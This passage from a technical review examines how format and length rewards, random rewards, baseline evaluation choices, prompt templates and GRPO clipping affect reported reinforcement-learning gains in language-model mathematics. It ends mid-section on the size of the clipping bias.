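Both extreme settings of $p$ failed. With $p = 1.0$, nothing penalised long responses, and they soon approached the length limit, where the software cut them off. With $p = 0.1$, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy fell after an early rise. Four settings between 0.4 and 0.8 gave averages from 55.4 to 57.4. Xin and colleagues also reproduced a reward from earlier work that adds the fraction $x$ directly to a correctness reward. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit and being cut off, and accuracy suffered badly. The correctness reward did not prevent this, because a longer response always earned more than a shorter one with the same result.

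Xin and colleagues tested a version of their curve made of two straight lines, with the same peak and the same values at both ends. It averaged 51.0, below the format reward on its own. This result casts doubt on their conclusion that the exact shape of the curve matters little. Either the shape does matter, or two runs of almost the same recipe can differ by six points, in which case the 3.8-point lead over the correctness run could be due to variation between runs.

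The format-and-length reward outperformed one correctness run, but a correctness reward can produce better results than that run did. Liu and colleagues had trained the same base model with a correctness reward, and their model scored higher than the correctness run, averaging 60.0 in Xin and colleagues' own evaluation.

The statement that training on format and length achieves more than 90% of the performance of correctness training across all six models needs similar caution, because it compares final scores. The 72B model scored 62.7 after format and length training, which is 97% of the 64.5 it scored after correctness training, but the untrained model's 56.2 was already 87% of that score. Format and length training produced 78% of the gain from correctness training for that model, 85% for OctoThinker and 88% for Mathstral.

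Xin and colleagues conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning mostly activates knowledge from pretraining. To test this, they counted the problems that each 7B model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On MATH-500, the share was 94.0% before training and between 94.0% and 94.4% afterwards, so no reward made many new problems solvable. But the high starting score left little room for new ability to show. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 19 of 30 problems, both format-trained models solved 20, and the correctness-trained model solved 22. These results fit the activation account for format rewards but are less conclusive for correctness rewards.

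When Xin and colleagues switched clipping off, the format-and-length model still averaged 55.0, so its improvement does not depend on clipping, whatever effect clipping has when rewards are random. They also tested the 7B models on programming and science questions after training on mathematics alone. On CRUXEval, which requires a model to predict what a short program outputs, the score rose from 27.5% to 57.6% with the format and length reward (at $p = 0.8$) but fell to 20.9% with the correctness reward. Training on mathematics problems without answers probably did not teach the model to trace programs, so the gain more likely came from a change in how it sets out its answers.

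### Twelve problems out of thirty

The abstract of the *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* preprint gives 40.0% accuracy on AIME 2024 for a 7B model trained without answers. The abstract of the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 33.3% for the same method. The figures differ because they come from different training data. The model trained on MATH problems solved 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and the model trained on DeepScaleR solved 10. Training with the correctness reward gave 8 of 30 with either dataset.

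The gap between 40.0% and the correctness run's 26.7% is four problems, and each model attempted the problems once. Even if the two models differed on only those four, the same model would solve all four by chance one time in eight.

In the MATH-trained run, the format and length reward produced a higher overall average than the correctness reward (55.7 against 52.1) only because of AIME, whose 30 problems carry the same weight in the average as the 500 in MATH-500. Both rewards led to a score of 73.0% on MATH-500, and format and length solved two fewer AMC problems.

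### A small bonus beside a correctness reward

Developers usually add a format reward to a correctness reward instead of using it alone. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so even a small format bonus has full strength when all the answers are equally right or wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus has much less effect, for example if a right answer earns 1 and correct tags add 0.1.

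| Group of four rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two with tags | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One right with tags, two wrong with tags, one wrong without | 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +1.72, −0.50, −0.50, −0.72 |

In the mixed group, the tags are worth 0.22 to a wrong answer, while being right is worth ten times as much. In the group with no right answer, the tags are worth 2, so on questions that are too hard for the model, it learns only the form of the response.

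The strength of the push depends on how common the tags are. If all answers in a group are equally right or wrong and a fraction $q$ of them has the tags, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{tags}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{no tags}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With eight rollouts, if only one has the tags, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. This strong push toward a rare success helps explain why models pick up a format in so few steps. Later in training, if seven have the tags and one lacks them, that one gets −2.65 on all its tokens, including any correct math. Once all eight have the tags, the bonus has no effect, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

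A filter that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, like the one in *DAPO*, would remove the problem, but only if it tests correctness separately from format. A filter that tests the total reward would keep a group of wrong answers if some had tags and others did not.

The terms can also be multiplied. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a problem over several rounds and multiplied the correctness reward by an efficiency reward for using fewer rounds. A wrong answer gets 0 however few rounds it takes, so the model learns nothing about efficiency from a group of wrong answers. Groups of right answers still have the scaling problem. With a maximum of five rounds, a right answer gets 1 if it takes one round and 0.96 if it takes two. If a group is split evenly between the two, this gap of 0.04 again produces advantages of +1 and −1.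 Adding the efficiency reward cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output on AIME 2024 from 23,400 tokens to 13,100, and its accuracy from 50.9% to 44.0%. The scaling may have contributed to the loss of accuracy, but Yan and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Removing the format term

The calculation predicts that a format term will do nothing if the model already produces the required form. A result in *STVG-R1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) matches this prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and video, to identify which numbered object in a clip matches a description and when the described event takes place. The reward gave up to one point for the timing, one point for the right object and one point for putting the reasoning and the answer in tags. Removing the point for tags left the training curves nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues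 explain that the model already handles these tags, which their prompt also requests.

A format term can also be redundant because the correctness reward already enforces the format, as Hu and colleagues argued for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. This enforcement is stricter in Yan and colleagues' method, where each round has to end with either a conclusion or a tagged summary that the software passes to the next round. If the model breaks the format, the software ends the attempt, which then normally has no correct final answer to reward. Yan and colleagues first taught the format through supervised fine-tuning, then trained with a correctness reward and no format reward. This second stage raised the 1.5B model from 29.5% to 50.9% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. They ran no comparison with a format term, so the result shows that the term was unnecessary here but not whether it would have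 helped.

In other ablations, removing the format reward lowered accuracy. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems in ten languages, and for most rollouts the prompt named a randomly chosen language to reason in. Responses earned one point for a correct answer and another for a reasoning section followed by an answer after a fixed marker. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, removing the format point lowered the 7B model's average from 75.9% to 71.7% and the 3B model's from 64.7% to 61.6%. Without it, the models sometimes skipped the reasoning, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially in languages such as Thai and Swahili. These models had been told to work in languages they handle poorly, so they were far less likely to follow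 the format without a reward than Qwen2.5-VL was to use its tags.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates at once. Some required tags around the reasoning, some required a separate section for checking the work, and others left the form free. Each template had its own format reward, usually with partial credit for each tag. When Lu and colleagues removed these rewards and kept only the correctness reward, the model did not follow most of the templates' instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Its accuracy stayed below that of the full method throughout and collapsed at about 1,500 steps, while the full method kept improving beyond 2,000.

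Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the format rewards keeping the model writing in several styles, which made it less likely to overfit to one. Easier answer extraction can't explain it, because the correctness reward required a boxed answer in both runs. Runs with a single template collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, so removing the format rewards eliminated most of the stability that the extra templates had added.

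### Tightening the rule

Lu and colleagues also found that a stricter format reward can cause the collapse that their milder ones delayed. Models sometimes keep writing gibberish after giving an answer, so the group tried awarding the format point only if no more than 70 characters followed the last boxed answer. This rule led to early collapse and much lower accuracy. The group gives no scores for this run, so it is weaker evidence than their removal test, for which they plot accuracy throughout training.

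They suspect that the rule restricted the model too much, and recommend simple rewards that add up points for separate features. The advantage formula suggests how an all-or-nothing rule might do damage. A response with a correct box and a two-sentence closing remark loses the whole format point, as would a response with no box. If the other seven responses in its group follow the rule and all eight answers are right, its advantage is −2.65, and the update makes its entire solution less likely. Partial credit doesn't remove this effect, since the same scaling applies, but it gives a near miss a higher reward than a complete failure when both occur in a group.

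A format rule can also set a minimum length. Wu and colleagues gave the format point only if the reasoning section had at least 100 characters, to stop the model from writing almost nothing there and going straight to the answer. A tag check alone would reward an empty section, but even with the minimum, 100 characters of filler would earn the point. Wu and colleagues did not test the minimum separately from the rest of the format reward. For an untrained base model, they also deducted 0.5 when the model answered and then invented a new exercise. This deduction targets the same habit as the 70-character limit, but it does not penalise an ordinary closing sentence.

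Zeng and colleagues tested the harshest rule in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, giving −1 to any response that broke the format. They concluded that rigid format rewards penalise exploration, especially in base models that follow instructions poorly at first. For example, suppose that in a group of four responses, a boxed right answer earns 1, a boxed wrong answer earns 0, and an unboxed right answer and an unboxed wrong answer each earn −1. The advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training reinforces the boxed wrong answer and suppresses the unboxed right one. Such groups are rare in a model that boxes nearly everything, but in a weak base model that seldom uses a box, much of the correct reasoning is in the penalised responses.

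## Re-scored baselines and changed prompt templates

The gain from training is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's, so anything that lowers the untrained model's score makes the training look more effective. Researchers can check for this problem without any training by changing the prompt or the scoring program and measuring how much the score changes. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores anywhere from 0% to 69% depending on the prompt, a wider range than any reward in the previous sections produced.

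### One model, several prompts

Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with DeepSeek's R1 template, the shorter Qwen-Math template, the question alone, and the traditional prompt of four solved examples followed by the question. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with greedy decoding and at most 3,000 tokens per response.

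| Prompt | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

One number behind this table is a misprint: Liu and colleagues give the 7B model's AIME score without a template as 0.2. The other four scores in that row add up to 170.8, so an average of 38.2 requires a fifth score of about 20. The 0.2 is evidently a fraction, or 6 problems out of 30. They also state that dropping the template improves performance by about 60%, which is a relative increase over the four-example prompt (38.2 / 23.8), not 60 points.

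The same weights solve 345 of the 500 MATH-500 problems when given the bare question, so the zero under the R1 template can't be a measure of mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference. Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math, and Liu and colleagues hypothesise that each question was followed directly by its answer. A bare question would then look like the pretraining text, and a template would make it less familiar.

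Two of their results fit this idea. When they gave base models 500 MATH questions without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every one, while Llama and DeepSeek models did better with the R1 template. They also continued pretraining a small Llama model on mathematics, then on questions joined directly to answers. That model averaged 0.14 before reinforcement learning with the R1 template and 20.7 after. A version trained without the question-and-answer text went from 6.0 to 14.8. The near-zero start resembles that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but doesn't prove that Alibaba formatted its data the same way.

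The effect also appears in a larger, general-purpose model when scores are averaged over repeated runs. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen2.5-32B base model eight times on MATH-500. It averaged 70.1% without a template, and 46.8% and 41.7% with two templates that included an instruction to box the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the scores were 34.9%, 34.9% and 32.3% in the same order, so the loss also depends on the task.

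Dropping the template does not help every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with a math prompt inside their own chat template, and lost accuracy without one. Using the same prompt for two models can therefore put one at a disadvantage.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a 2025 post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes putting lorem ipsum placeholder text around each question. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with its official prompt, and higher than with two other prompts from the literature. Adding 19.4 points to the 49.4% starting score in the *Spurious Rewards* paper gives 68.8%, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues measured with no template.

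Because placeholder text contains no mathematics, the near-match suggests that the official prompt lowers the model's performance and that the filler helps mostly by replacing it, though the two groups used different evaluation setups. With filler text, the untrained model also scores within 2 points of the 70.8% that the model reached after 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards. The team says its false-reward results held across several prompts, so one unlucky prompt does not fully explain them.

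### Training to recover from a template

If a template hides ability that the model already has, training with that template can appear to improve the model a lot. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts, using Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO without the division by length and standard deviation. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40% on the five benchmarks, but their gains were very different because they started from different scores.

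| Prompt in training | Before | After | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | about 40 | about 32 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | about 40 | about 16 |
| No template | 33.1 | about 40 | about 7 |

A developer who used only the R1 template would credit training with more than four times the gain that a developer who used no template would, even though their models end up about equally good. Liu and colleagues say the template destroys the model's ability and reinforcement learning then reconstructs it. They are right that much of the 32-point gain is recovery, but "destroys" is a little strong, because the template doesn't change the weights and the ability returns as soon as the template is removed.

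Liu and colleagues tried four sets of training questions, from 57,000 varied problems down to 2,000 exercises in basic arithmetic. The choice of set mattered most when the template fitted the model badly. With the R1 template, accuracy levelled off lower when the model trained on narrow sets. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Grade-school problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training mainly reinforced correct reasoning that the model could already do. When the template fits badly, training has to teach the model more, so the questions need to be more varied.

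Liu and colleagues set a good example by reporting the base model's scores both with and without a template. Their best model, Oat-Zero-7B, which they trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen-Math template, averages 51.4. That is 24.9 points above the base model with the same template, but only 13.2 above the base model with none. The choice of baseline matters even more for the 32B model. A version that Zeng and colleagues trained scored 89.2% on MATH-500 in Hu, Lu and colleagues' evaluation, a gain of 42.4 points over the base model with the same template and 19.1 points over the base model without one.

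Both differences can be informative. The larger one measures how much more useful the model becomes to someone who has to use that template, while the smaller one is closer to how much training improved the model's mathematical ability.

### The starting scores in seven papers

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that several well-known results had this problem. For each of seven popular papers, they compared the reported score of the untrained model with the score in Alibaba's official releases or in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The seven included a paper on training with a single example, three on rewarding a model's own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*.

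Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than these references did. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's reference score. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the low baselines come from answer formats and parsing, sampling temperatures, limits on output length and the absence of solved examples, all of which can be fixed without changing the model's weights.

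*Spurious Rewards* reports a baseline of 49.4% on MATH-500 for the untrained model. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, averaged over three runs. With their baseline, the gain for the coin-toss reward falls from 21.4 points (70.8 − 49.4) to 6.5 points (70.8 − 64.3). The table recalculates the gains for the other rewards in the same way.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
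|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Wrong label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the format reward produces no gain by the end of training. Shao and colleagues write that the gain from random rewards nearly matches the gain from ground truth, but it is 74% as large with their baseline and 46% as large with the higher one. The model trained on ground truth scores 7.7 points above the one trained on random rewards in either case, because changing the shared baseline changes both gains equally. This criticism therefore applies much less to comparisons between rewards than to the size of any one gain.

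Some of the comparisons in the essay favour the untrained model, because Alibaba's official scores for it come from prompts with solved examples, while a trained model may have had to answer without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. That demand is reasonable if the method is claimed to give the model new ability, but less reasonable if the aim was to make the model work without examples.

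### Would better scoring lift the trained model too?

A reader of the essay raised the more serious objection that the corrected subtraction uses the trained model's score from one evaluation setup and the untrained model's score from another. A better setup might add 15 points to both scores, and the original gain would then be unchanged. A fair comparison would run the same good setup on the model before and after training.

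The authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the papers had not released the trained weights. They asked whether reinforcement learning is really improving reasoning if different settings at test time can raise accuracy. The reader then proposed a milder conclusion, that the papers offer too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims are false. That seems the right reading of the essay on its own, because comparing published numbers can't rule out that different settings would raise both models' accuracy equally.

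Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the kind of test the reader wanted, but on other models. They tested three released models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the same setup as the base model, tuning the sampling settings for each. On MATH-500, the trained models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, against 64.3% for the base model, so gains of 12 to 15 points remained.

The 79.4% is the score of Oat-Zero-7B, for which Liu and colleagues had reported 80.0%. The standardised setup barely changed the trained model's score but raised the base model's by 13.7 points over its 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template. The gain from training therefore shrank from 29.4 points to 15.1. On AIME 2024, the trained model's score fell from 43.3% in one greedy pass to 28.0% averaged over ten runs, compared with 20.7% for the base model.

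A better setup doesn't raise scores equally before and after training, at least for this model. That makes sense if training had already fixed the problems that the setup works around. Xin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched from greedy decoding to sampling. These results don't directly show how a better setup would affect the models trained on false rewards, but Spurious Rewards now links to its models, so this can be checked.

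The 64.3% baseline isn't definitive either. Prompting the untrained model with the bare question gave 69.0%, and training with the coin-toss reward gained 1.8 points over that score. A model this sensitive to its prompt may have no single correct baseline, but using the best untrained score anyone has found keeps the estimate of the gain conservative.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

A scoring program can also inflate a gain even when both models get the same prompt. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) isolated this effect by storing each model's outputs and scoring them twice. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answers a multiple-choice science question by writing that the correct answer is B, while the version that Zeng and colleagues trained on mathematics puts B in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxes credits only the trained model.

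Lyu took the scoring programs from public code and compared them with a new program that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. If $g_{\text{public}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gains that the two programs find in the same outputs, the share of the gain that comes from format is

$$\frac{g_{\text{public}} - g_{\text{new}}}{g_{\text{public}}}.$$

The main result covers four pairs of untrained and trained 7B models, three based on Qwen2.5 and one on Mistral. The trained models had been rewarded on mathematics, and Lyu tested each pair on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points when scored with the public programs and 4.0 when scored with the new one. About 82% of the 22.5 points therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure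 was 77%.

The measured gain from training can vary widely with the program used to score answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, two programs that read only boxed answers gave a gain of 30.6 points. One that also accepts letters in the text gave a gain of 1.0, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8. Lyu's program gave a gain of 9.8, which Lyu considers too high because the program missed some of the untrained model's answers.

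The format share varied across models and prompts, so the 82% is not a general rate. For a 32B model trained with the *DAPO* recipe, the share was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it. The trained model seldom used a box unless asked, probably because *DAPO*'s template asks for a final line that starts with "Answer:". In a pilot with a different prompt, the share for one of the 7B pairs on one test was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the main prompts.

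It also doesn't carry over to the mathematics tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, both the untrained and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so scoring only the boxed answers produced almost no false gain. This is compatible with the earlier estimates that better readability explains much of the format reward's effect on MATH-500, because those estimates also count responses that no scoring program could read correctly. These responses never reach an answer, perhaps because the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit.

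Lyu had to leave out Qwen2.5-1.5B because nearly all of the base model's outputs reached the length limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised score of 3.3% for that model on MATH-500 is probably a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

Other researchers have controlled the prompt instead of the scoring. According to Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) and Chilaka and colleagues (2026) did this and found that part of the gain remained. Wang and Heckel went further and first used reinforcement learning to adapt every model, including the base models, to the test's format and style. Most of the gap between base and fine-tuned models then disappeared. But their method changes the weights, so it may improve more than the base model's format.

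### When the template changes after training

A model trained under one template may lose its gain when a user writes a different prompt. But at least one learned habit, putting the answer in a box, carries over well. In Lyu's tests on non-mathematical questions, when neither model reached its length limit, 81.9% of the trained models' readable answers contained a box, compared with 34.7% for the untrained models. Half of these prompts added no request for a box.

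The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Lu and colleagues' 13-template run, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They tested the model with different templates at intervals during training. Its accuracy was similar under all of them, and it still changed its layout to suit each one. Before training, the base model's average score in Liu and colleagues' tests ranged from 7.9 to 33.1, depending on the prompt.

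The test by Lu and colleagues shows, as intended, that no single template was responsible for their results. It is weaker evidence about prompts in general, because the plot covers only the model trained on varied templates, and a model trained on one template might have become just as steady. The test templates also seem to come from the training set. A stricter test would train one model on a single template and another on many, then give both a template that neither had seen.

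Studies of ordinary fine-tuning on other tasks come closer to that design. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on more templates generally performed better and varied less between prompts. The choice of templates also mattered, since one small Llama model did better with two than with three. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned to draw random numbers from a stated distribution, always with the same prompt wording. The gains persisted when the researchers began the prompt with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, rephrased the request as a question or wrote it as structured data. In every model, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it. Training on a single template evidently doesn't always make a model depend on that template's wording, though these changes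 are milder than replacing a chat template with a bare question.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to prompt changes. *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, pairs each problem with a rewording that has the same solution. When both answers had to be right, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 0.76%, while GPT-5.1 and two other models lost more. The experiment reworded the problems but did not change the prompt template.

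Some trained behaviour does depend on a single word. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes how to make a model reason a moderate amount by inserting the word that opened the reasoning in its training examples. For a 4-billion-parameter model whose examples began with "We", inserting that word raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.4% without reasoning to 88.8%. For Qwen3-8B, whose examples began with "Okay", inserting "We" had almost no effect.

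## Mathematical analysis and ablation of the training algorithm

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain under the coin-toss reward is smaller when measured against a fairer baseline, but the training still changed how the model solves problems. Three research groups have looked for what in the training algorithm determined the direction of that change. They calculated what the average update should be, then removed or replaced parts of the algorithm and trained again, but they disagree about what they found.

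### Why the average update is zero

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to raise its expected reward, $J(\theta)$. When a fair coin sets the reward to 0 or 1, every response earns one half on average, so $J(\theta) = 1/2$ for every model. Because $J(\theta)$ is constant, the true policy gradient (the direction in which expected reward rises fastest) is exactly zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) begin *Heuristics Considered Harmful* with this observation. They argue that accuracy averaged over several runs should stay constant under random rewards, which makes these rewards a good test of the training algorithm.

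In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from rollouts. For each token it uses the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gave the token when it wrote the rollout and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that it gives the token now. Without clipping, a token contributes its rollout's advantage $A$ times the gradient of this ratio. The coin does not depend on the text, so the average splits into two factors:

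$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho_t] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho_t] = 0.$$

Shao and colleagues derive this result in an appendix. Dividing by the group's standard deviation or by the response's length does not change it, because neither step makes the coin flip depend on the text.

The updates cancel only on average, so a single run can still drift. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which analyses training with noisy rewards, also cautions that a result about the expected gradient does not necessarily hold for the change in the weights.

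### How clipping could favour likely habits

Clipping breaks the cancellation. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the model writes 1,024 rollouts per step, and the software makes eight updates, each from a mini-batch of 128 rollouts. At the first update, the model is still the one that wrote the rollouts, so every ratio is 1. By the eighth it has changed seven times, and some ratios have drifted. For each token, GRPO maximises

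$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token's ratio has passed 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises its probability. Below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer lowers it. Pushes back toward the old probability still count in full.

| Ratio | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average under a coin toss |
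|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token | None | Upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the token | Lowers the token | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers the token | Downward |

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives a formula for this average. If the advantage is equally likely to be $+|A|$ or $-|A|$, the expected clipped objective is $-|A|\,D(\rho)/2$, where $D(\rho)$ is the distance of the ratio from the permitted range. It is zero inside the range and decreases as the ratio moves outside it in either direction, so on average clipping pulls the model back toward the old policy.

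Clipping pulls token probabilities back toward the old model, but Shao and colleagues point out that the permitted range is proportional to the token's old probability. If a token's old probability was 0.02, clipping pushes it down once it rises to 0.024 and up once it falls to 0.016. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. The same is true of every token whose old probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. They conclude that clipping moves probability toward whatever the model was already likely to write.

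Likely tokens probably gain mainly because rare ones lose. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The rare token, at 0.02, reaches its upper limit of 0.024 if its score rises by about 0.19, and its lower limit of 0.016 if its score falls by about 0.23. Random movements will therefore trigger the downward push on rare tokens slightly more often than the upward push. The likely token, at 0.85, reaches its lower limit of 0.68 only if its score falls by 0.98, which should seldom happen in one step.

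A model can still learn rare behaviour when the reward is informative. Training replaces the old model at every step, so a token whose probability grows by 20% each time goes from 0.02 to above 0.85 in 21 steps. A correctness reward can push in one direction for that long. A coin-toss reward has no consistent direction, so only noise can counteract a small bias in the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues identify writing Python as the likely habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same bias would not help models that never write Python or write it badly, which fits the pattern of gains across models.

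The weakest step in the argument is applying limits on single tokens to the use of Python, which is a feature of whole solutions. If the choice to use Python came down to one token with a probability of 0.65, that token would still have an upper limit of 0.78. The argument holds only if there are questions on which the model is already nearly certain to use Python, or if solutions consist mostly of nearly certain tokens.

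The run in which only one rollout in a thousand earned a reward is also awkward for this account. The strength of the clipping bias is proportional to

$$\mu = P(A>0)\;\mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0].$$

For groups of 16, $\mu$ is about 0.48 when the chance of a reward is 0.5 and about 0.004 when the chance is 0.001. The bias is over 100 times weaker in the second case, yet the model improved about as much. An optimiser that rescales gradients could offset much of this difference, because it would amplify the weak bias along with the weak noise.

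### Training without the clip

If clipping gives random rewards their direction, removing it should stop the gains. Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways. They switched it off in the code, which kept eight updates per step; they enlarged the mini-batch to all 1,024 rollouts; and they reduced the number of questions per step from 64 to eight, which yields one mini-batch of 128 rollouts. The two batch changes leave a single update per step, when every ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

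In the main comparison, none of the runs without clipping reproduced the rise in accuracy and Python use within 650 steps. Clipping also raised the average probability the model assigned to tokens in its own rollouts, which stayed roughly constant without clipping. This is direct evidence that clipping makes the model more likely to produce the outputs it already tends to produce.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds gave a less clear result. The runs with clipping improved consistently, and those with changed batches stayed within a stable range. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in the code, the results became extremely erratic, with no meaningful improvement on average, although several runs reached high accuracy. They suspect that random rewards in groups of 16 produce very noisy updates, which can reinforce a useful pattern by accident.

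The stable runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they made one update per step instead of eight. In the 200-step comparison across seeds, they made only 200 updates, which a run with clipping makes in 25 steps, so they may have had too few updates to drift. The 650-step comparison is fairer because it allows 650 updates, and the clipped run had clearly improved within 50 steps, or 400 updates. But with the larger mini-batch, each update also averages eight times as many rollouts, which removes much of the noise that could change the model.

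The number and size of the mini-batches stay fixed only when clipping is switched off in the code, and that is the version in which some runs succeeded. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes these successes to mean that clipping may affect stability without being necessary for every gain. Shao and colleagues themselves wrote in June 2025 that other factors might contribute.

### Other algorithms with the same coin

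Oertell and colleagues kept the random reward but replaced the whole algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems with four algorithms, two of which follow the true policy gradient or a close variant of it.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. For $k$ rollouts with average reward $\bar r$, the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

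REBEL takes pairs of responses and fits the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. When rewards are assigned by coin toss, that difference is zero on average, so the best fit leaves the model unchanged. The other two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, use clipping.

RLOO and REBEL improved the model when rewards were correct and left its accuracy flat when rewards were random. Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO considerably raised or lowered accuracy. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation, which can make an update differ from the true gradient.

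In a group of 16, RLOO's advantage is 16/15 times GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. When rewards come from a fair coin flip, the standard deviation is usually near 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the advantages but cannot give them a direction. This leaves clipping as the source of any systematic bias in GRPO, though larger updates could still account for some of the wider swings.

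However, one run rising and another falling is what one would expect from a model that drifts in no consistent direction, so it is not evidence of a systematic bias. Oertell and colleagues found a consistent direction only in a much simpler problem, a two-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with the same average reward. GRPO shifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. The bandit involves no pretraining or mathematics, so the preference must come from the algorithm. This supports Shao and colleagues on the direction of the bias, but does not show that it is strong enough to move a language model's score by 20 points.

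### Is the clipping bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues examine its size in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, posted in 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with rewards assigned by a fair coin flip, using the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao and colleagues. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

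They then compared two parts of the training objective. For a response of $L$ tokens, the unclipped part and the correction from the upper limit are

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1.2}(1.2-\rho_t)\,A.$$

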